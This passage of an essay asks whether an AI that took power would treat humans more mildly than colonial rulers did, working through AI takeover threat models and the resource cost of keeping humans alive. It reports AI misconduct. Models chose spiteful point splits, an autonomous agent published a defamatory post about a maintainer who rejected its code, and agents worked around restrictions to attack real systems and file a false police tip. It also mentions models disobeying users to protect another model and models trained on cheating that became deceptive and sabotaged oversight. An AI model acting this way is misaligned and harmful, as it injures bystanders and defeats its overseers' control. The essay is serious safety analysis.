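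Training could also reward an AI for beating others instead of for doing well. Suppose that each of *n* agents is rewarded with its own score minus the average score of the rest. Each point a rival gains then lowers the agent's reward by 1/(*n* − 1). With one rival, that is a full point, so the agent will accept any loss smaller than the one it inflicts. With a hundred rivals, it is only 0.01 points, so the agent rarely benefits from taking a loss to hurt one of them. Spite should therefore be more of a danger in training contests between two agents than in large ones, and only where an agent can lower its rival's score.

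This remains a hypothesis about AI training. Even an AI that had learned spite in such contests might direct it only at its rivals in them, just as people who play chess ruthlessly are not usually cruel to their neighbours.

### Rank among competing agents

Zador and LeCun's argument depends on AI systems never having gone through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replies that they are going through something like it now. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports his view that competition among companies and armed forces to build AI will favour systems that are selfish and seek dominance. The competition seems real, but selection favours whatever the selectors reward, and customers mostly reward AI systems for being useful to them. Dog breeders also selected for centuries and got an animal much tamer than the wolf. Competition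 in war, or among AIs that no longer need customers, might favour nastier systems.

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from different companies for signs of envy. Each model chose among four ways of dividing points between itself and another model, and could change its choice after learning who was ahead and what the other had picked. In one version of the game, a model could take 5 points and give its rival 7, or take 4 and give its rival 2.

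Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second option every time. A model from the French company Mistral, which the researchers describe as the most cooperative of the eight, also chose it reliably. Choosing 4 and 2 over 5 and 7 means giving up one point so that the rival gets five fewer. With a weight of *w* on the rival's points, the options are worth 4 + 2*w* and 5 + 7*w*, so 4 and 2 is better only if *w* is below −0.2. By this measure, even the Mistral model was slightly malicious.

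The wording of the task is a more likely explanation. The instructions presented the game as an evaluation, and Claude justified its choice by saying that a small advantage was reasonable in a competitive evaluation. The models may have thought they were supposed to win. This would still be a form of status-seeking, but one prompted by the experimenters' instructions.

Some models went further. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, chose options that hurt its rival badly even when it lost points itself, and a Qwen model gave up four points to lower the score of an opponent that had just played aggressively. Grok 3 mini mostly pursued its own score. In a separate questionnaire, Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to the idea of a more intelligent rival with "The audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating." Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may describe emotions they do not have.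 The models' choices are better evidence than their questionnaire answers, and those choices differed so much between models that AI models probably share no general attitude toward rank.

### The rejected programmer of February 2026

Willison (2026) reports that in February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to the code of matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. The account was running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own for long periods. The improvement was plainly the work of an AI, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps to maintain matplotlib, turned it down. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him for prejudice.

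The AI agent's post about Shambaugh was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts about him. It looks like revenge for a slight. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, which would make the post a means to an end.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and published the file that set its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let people bully it and not to back down when it was right, but also not to be obnoxious. The agent could edit this file, so it is unclear which lines the operator wrote. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a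 human was pretending to be an AI.

If the agent did act alone, its conduct supports the worry about status more than the worry about hatred. Someone had given it a proud character, or it had drifted into one, and it reacted to a public rejection as a proud character would. It later posted an apology and attacked nobody else, so it does not seem to have borne a grudge. But a few boastful sentences were apparently enough to make it act this way, without anyone telling it to be cruel or tricking it out of its safety training.

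### Harm in the course of a task

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 look quite different. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that the company's agents had interfered with government websites during testing. According to Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

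In the case that drew most attention, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it sent false information about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. Nothing suggests that the model wanted to hurt them. The page had a tip form, filling in forms was the task, and the model either did not consider the people who might read the tip or gave them no weight.

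Ignorance alone could explain this case, since the model may have taken the page for part of an exercise, but it does not explain everything. Earlier in 2026, Claude models had attacked real computer systems while working on cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic found that they pursued only the exercise, never hid what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task. But when its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. Anthropic has reason to describe its own product's behaviour kindly, but it published this unflattering transcript.

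Attacking a stranger's computer to finish an exercise is instrumental violence in miniature, closer to the rubber sentries than to Dyer's crawling order.

Models sometimes act on aims of their own. Anthropic has described tests in which a model disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence a human colleague. Protecting another AI is the opposite of spite, but it could still harm people whose interests conflict with that AI's.

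### From present models to a superintelligence

All this evidence comes from systems whose hostility is shallow, in that it varies from model to model, appears after odd training or instructions, and often disappears after a little more training. A superintelligence might have even less of it. If developers train an AI mostly on whether it gets results, its conduct will depend less on imitating people, and training will tend to remove passions that interfere with plans, as strong anger interfered with the blackmail. Wang and colleagues saw a hint of this when they trained models on real coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

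A more capable AI could also be worse than present models. Current models mostly keep up a character for one conversation, but a more capable AI might keep one up for years and remember everyone who had opposed it. The AI considered here is misaligned by definition, so its developers' efforts to make it kind would have failed, at least in part. That failure would not necessarily make it malicious, but it might not keep the friendly manner of today's assistants.

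The three motives differ in how likely they are to last. Hatred of humans would bring a superintelligence no advantage, so it would probably have to come from an accident of training that nobody corrected. Retaliation is useful only while somebody can threaten the AI, but an AI that had come to value punishment for its own sake would continue after the threat had gone. Concern for rank depends mainly on whether one AI rules or several. If several shared power, each would have reason to look strong to the others, and people could suffer from a rivalry that had nothing to do with them, as the Herero may have suffered from Trotha's feud with Leutwein.

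## Whether custody without malice would be less cruel

The argument that AI custody would be milder than colonial rule has three premises: malice caused much of the cruelty in the colonies, an AI would have no malice, and everything else would be the same. If all three are true, the cruelty that came from malice would disappear, and humans under an AI would suffer less than the Herero or the Huitoto did.

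Malice caused some of the cruelty, including the crawling order at Amritsar and probably many of the Herero deaths in the desert, but most of the deaths in the German camps and the Indian famine would have happened without it. An AI would plausibly lack hatred, but it is less certain that it would never retaliate or compete for rank. These doubts reduce the benefit without eliminating it, so an AI could still be a somewhat milder ruler.

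The assumption that everything else would be the same is the weakest of the three. A colonial governor without malice would still be very different from an AI. He needed people to work and pay taxes, he answered to superiors and newspapers, and he could feel pity or shame. An AI might have none of these restraints. Unlike him, it would also know what causes scurvy and could feed people for almost nothing. These differences could easily matter more than the absence of malice.

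### Why an indifferent AI would not keep humans

The places colonial rulers wanted were usually inhabited, and the rulers seldom managed without the inhabitants. An AI that had taken all power could manage without humans. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects that everyone would die if such an AI had no motive to keep humans alive and nobody gave it one. The most likely cause would be industry that boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart for material.

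Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues against the hope that an AI with a whole solar system to use would leave the Earth alone. An AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would need a reason to give.

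People have wiped out rainforest species they never thought about by clearing the forest, and an indifferent AI could destroy humans in the same way. It might instead ignore humans as people ignore plankton, but people have no better use for most of the matter in plankton. Humans might also be harder to ignore, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. An AI that ignored humans would not be their custodian, because deciding where they live and what they may use requires paying them some attention.

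If humans are in an AI's custody, the AI must have some reason to keep them. It might care about them slightly, gain something by trading with them, find them interesting, or be following human instructions that it has misunderstood. Each reason would lead it to protect different things.

### What slight care would buy

Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive, either because it cared or because someone else would compensate it. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AI would keep them alive.

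A slight motive could fail if the AI were so impatient that even a month's delay outweighed it, or if several AIs were racing each other and none would risk slowing down. The AI might also never get round to acting on it, just as people and organisations seldom act on very small priorities.

Others are much less hopeful. A reader replied under Greenblatt's notes that developers who could make an AI care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. The reader thought an AI that took over with some concern for people would almost always have a distorted version of that concern, and might run crude simulations of humans who constantly praised it. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that the AI would kill everyone. They think most of the ways people might survive would still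 be catastrophic. None of these estimates rests on much evidence.

An AI that cared only slightly about people would not necessarily give them a good life. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and shelters would take more than running copies of their minds on computers. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared very little might destroy the biosphere and still keep everyone alive indoors.

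The AI might also have a poor idea of how to help. Pessimists argue that people's wishes are inconsistent, and that an AI could ruin people by granting one wish after another until they ended up in a situation they would never have chosen. Critics reply that most people try something else when a creature plainly hates their help. Ordinary human kindness does work that way, but it includes the habit of asking people what they want, and an AI could want people to do well by some measure without having that habit.

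### Trade, curiosity and misunderstood instructions

Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own thirty hot dogs and thirty buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all sixty buns and trades thirty of them for fifteen hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

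This result assumes that both workforces go on existing whatever happens, so it does not show that a worker is always worth more than his upkeep. Owners sent horses to glue factories once they had cars. Yudkowsky adds that it did not protect Native Americans either, because their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and if an AI could do more with that power than a person can, it would lose by feeding the person. Trade would therefore protect people only while they had something the AI could not get elsewhere with fewer resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI might spare people during a takeover to keep human allies, but this reason would disappear once it had won.

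An AI might keep humans as part of a trade with someone else. Greenblatt considers trade with aliens the AI might meet in space. He also considers acausal trade, in which an AI does what distant agents would want, without ever contacting them, because it expects them to do the same for it. Humans would then get whatever the trading partner wanted them to have. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps only a record of the people who once lived and sells a copy to aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes.

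They doubt that a superintelligence's curiosity would protect humans. They argue that it could learn about the world without feeling anything like fascination, and that if it did want interesting minds to study, it could build more interesting ones than ours. If it chose to study humans, they expect the result to be horrible. A researcher doesn't have to dislike mice to keep them in cages, infect them and kill them at the end of the experiment. He protects whatever makes them useful as specimens, and their comfort matters to him only where it affects the results.

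An AI might also keep humans because people once told it to. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms, which the ants cannot comprehend, and release them next to ant colonies in order to spear the animals. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first, which saddens the humans.

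In another memoir, a fungus is killing the ants. The humans have identified it but may take only actions that ants can recognise, which rules out developing a treatment. They lead infected ants away and watch many colonies collapse. In a third, the humans hold the Ant Hill sacred and fill other planets with scientists to defend it, but never alter it or let the ants leave.

Conitzer writes about an AI successfully aligned with its makers' wishes, not one that has seized power against them. His examples still apply to an AI that took over to carry out a garbled instruction. The anteater farms are the most disturbing example because they would look like cruelty to the ants, although nobody involved wishes the ants harm.

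| Why the AI keeps humans | What it would protect | What it could sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Slight care | Survival, and perhaps comfort | Anything that costs much more, including the Earth |
| Trade, or payment by others | Whatever it needs or the buyer wants | People with nothing to offer |
| Curiosity | Specimens and information | Comfort and consent |
| Misunderstood instructions | Whatever the instructions named | Whatever they left out |

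### Harms that would go and harms that could stay

An AI without malice would probably avoid some of the worst colonial practices. It would not make people crawl at the place where a mob had smashed one of its machines, or torture anyone for amusement, as witnesses said agents did on the Putumayo. It would not hunt people it had already beaten, as Trotha did in the Omaheke, unless it thought they were still dangerous. It might still use pain to get information or obedience, but a superintelligence would probably have easier ways to get both.

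Other harms require no malice. An AI might evict people from land to build power stations, or confine them because they were easier to feed and watch in one place. It might neglect the old and the sick if they did not serve its reason for keeping humans.

A custodian without malice might also limit the number of humans. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* responds to writers who gave a future AI reasons to preserve humanity, including the possibility that it would one day find a use for people. The paper accepts that there are valid reasons to keep some humans, but not nearly as many as are alive now. An AI that wanted humans in reserve would need only enough of them to breed from. It could reach that number by preventing births, without killing anyone, but many people would consider this one of the worst things it could do to them.

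An AI without malice could also still kill people who seemed to be a threat. Greenblatt guesses that even if industry did not wipe humans out, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of them on average. A weaker AI would probably kill more, because it would be less sure of winning without killing. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks humans would fight back, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

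After winning, an AI could guard people instead of killing them. Some optimists think that even several AI guards for each person would use almost none of its resources. If they are right, even very slight concern for people would make it prefer guarding them. The people it spared would live under constant surveillance, and the AI would have no obvious reason ever to end it.

### The arithmetic of a very small weight

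The weights used earlier for colonial rulers also apply to an AI, but its resources are so vast that even tiny weights matter. Suppose an AI controls the whole output of the Sun and values every unit of it equally. Human welfare counts as 1 if eight billion people live well on Earth, 0.2 if they live in bare shelters, 0 if they are all dead and −1 if the AI keeps them alive in misery.

Weights and resource use are both in trillionths of the AI's total resources. Leaving the Earth its sunlight takes about 450. Assume that providing shelters takes 1, and that keeping people in misery also takes 1. That allows a good deal for buildings and machinery, because Yudkowsky puts the power that all human bodies need at 800 gigawatts, about one five-hundredth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Each entry below is the weight multiplied by human welfare, minus the resources used.

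| Weight | Everyone dies | Shelters | Life on Earth | Misery | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1,000 | 0 | +199 | +550 | −1,001 | Life on Earth |
| +100 | 0 | +19 | −350 | −101 | Shelters |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −450 | −1 | Everyone dies |
| −100 | 0 | −21 | −550 | +99 | Misery |

A weight of 1,000 trillionths is only a billionth, but it is enough for the AI to support eight billion good lives. At a tenth of that weight, the AI provides only shelters. At zero, it provides nothing unless humans are useful to it, and then only as much as their usefulness justifies. It keeps a worker who produces 3 units and uses 2, but it will use another unit for his comfort only if he then produces at least one more.

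An AI might need no more resources to make people miserable than to shelter them, so even a very small negative weight on their welfare is dangerous. A colonial officer might not have thought a slight grudge worth the expense of acting on, but an AI with one could keep billions of people alive to suffer and hardly notice the resources it used. Its malice would be that of someone who wants revenge, since a hater in Aristotle's sense would be content to let them die.

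The figures for welfare and shelter are invented, and the result depends on how the AI values time. If the AI were so impatient that a month's delay would lose it a millionth of everything it valued, sparing the Earth could lose it 1,000,000 trillionths instead of 450, and a weight of 1,000 would be far too small. The calculation also assumes that the AI and the humans agree about what welfare is.

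### Factory farming as custody without hatred

Farm animals already live in the custody of a more intelligent species, and hardly anyone hates them. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, counts 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered for food in 2024, about 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. World meat production reached 374 million tonnes, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025).

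Most of these animals live in intensive confinement. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that farmers are keeping about 31 billion land animals at any one time, about 23 billion of them (74%) on factory farms. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports that including farmed fish raises the share to about 94%, but estimates of the number of fish range from 39 billion to 216 billion. The figures for land animals are also uncertain, since they depend partly on an older source with an unclear method, and "factory farm" has no agreed definition. The charity World Animal Protection (2025) gives a larger figure of 76 billion factory-farmed animals for 2020, because it counts a whole year's production and farmers kill most chickens within two months.

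Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered for meat* describes how farmers take calves from their mothers soon after birth, and castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic. These practices serve production, but they would be shocking if anyone did them out of spite.

The public is not wholly indifferent either. According to The Humane League's *Eight factory farming facts you need to know*, 77% of Americans are concerned about the welfare of farmed animals. The true level of concern may be lower, because the League campaigns against factory farming and it is easy to say that one is concerned. Slight care also does little for animals when it conflicts with something people want more. Many people evidently do care somewhat about animals, but they pay for a system that makes animals suffer because they care more about cheap meat.

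The comparison with farm animals fails in important ways. People keep farm animals to eat them, whereas a superintelligence would probably have no comparable use for human bodies. If so, even slight care for humans would have less self-interest to outweigh than it does on a farm. Horses may be a better guide. Their numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them, and many of those left are kept because people enjoy having them around. Farmers also compete on price, so giving each animal a little more space can put them at a disadvantage, while an AI with no rivals could provide for humans with little effect on its other goals. Humans can also explain what they want, which farm animals cannot do.

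Factory farming is strong evidence that people can inflict great suffering without hatred, but weak evidence that an AI would farm people. It is most relevant to an AI that needed humans for something, such as experiments.

### Pity, guilt and the objective attitude

If an AI lacked human passions altogether, it would also lack the ones that sometimes restrained colonial rulers. Lord Salisbury's guilt over the famine in Orissa made him press for relief in Bihar. Estorff was sickened by Trotha's policy, and later got the Nama off Shark Island. Bülow felt no pity for the Herero, but he worried about Germany's reputation abroad. An AI without malice would never behave like Trotha, but it might also lack Estorff's revulsion. Colonial officials also disagreed with each other, while an AI that ran everything through copies of itself might have no dissenters.

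Even anger has some value. In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding another person. In ordinary dealings, people resent injuries, feel grateful for kindness and forgive, and in doing so they treat the other person as someone who can answer for what he does. People can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude, as a doctor may towards a deranged patient, and see the other person as someone to manage, treat or train. They may fight him or even negotiate with him, but they do not quarrel or reason with him as an equal.

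An AI without resentment might manage all humans without regarding them as people who can deserve blame or dispute it. Dyer's crawling order was vicious, but it treated Indians as people who could deserve punishment, and they could reply that they did not deserve it. When the exiles at Wybalenna petitioned Queen Victoria, they were appealing to someone who could at least be ashamed. An AI might treat such a petition only as a sign of unrest and respond by improving the food or changing what people were allowed to read, so its subjects might live comfortably but never get an answer to their petition.

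Strawson's distinction doesn't make revenge preferable. Few of the people who had to crawl would have found comfort in being held responsible. Strawson also allowed that someone who takes the objective attitude can still feel pity, and even some kinds of love, so the attitude need not be cold.

An AI might not need anger to treat people as more than patients. Carlsmith thinks that being nice to agents with different values includes helping them on their own terms when this takes little sacrifice, treating them with dignity and leaving them alone within their own sphere. He contrasts this with "meddling preferences" about what other people do with things that are properly theirs. An AI could respect such boundaries without resenting anyone. But caring about human welfare would not be enough to make it do so, because it might want people to be healthy and happy and still run every part of their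 lives.

A better argument for hope is that caring for captives would take a negligible share of the resources of an AI that had a whole solar system to draw on. Colonial officials let people die to save money on blankets, fresh food and half a pound of grain a day. They had to care a fair amount about their subjects before they would pay for relief, but an AI might need only a trace of concern. If it had that trace, and nothing it wanted more stood in the way, it could feed and house its captives far better than any colonial government did, and cure their diseases.

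### Custody compared with extinction

Custody could be better or worse than extinction, since extinction would end everyone's suffering along with everything else. An indifferent AI has little reason to make custody much worse than extinction, because people have to stay alive to suffer and keeping them alive takes resources. It would usually kill them or let them die. A malicious AI could consider their suffering worth those resources.

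Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to have an active wish to harm people. He puts the chance that such a wish would lead to very many deaths at about 8%, and warns that some outcomes could be worse than death. For example, an AI might torment humans, or threaten to, in order to extract something from another party that cared about them. It could do this without malice if it believed the threat would work.

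An AI without malice could therefore still cause outcomes worse than death, through threats, experiments or something like the anteater farms. But the suffering would be a means or a by-product, so the AI would have a reason to stop if it found a more efficient way to get what it wanted. An AI that valued suffering for its own sake would have no such reason to stop and would look for ways to produce more, which a superintelligence would presumably find.

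How much the absence of malice matters depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. If extinction is worth 0, good lives in custody are worth 1, and lives of deliberate torment are worth −10, then a 3% chance of torment cancels out a 30% chance of good lives. If the absence of malice lowered the chance of torment to 0.3%, custody would be worth 0.27. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a small chance of malice could decide whether custody was worth hoping for, even if malice had little effect on the most likely outcomes.
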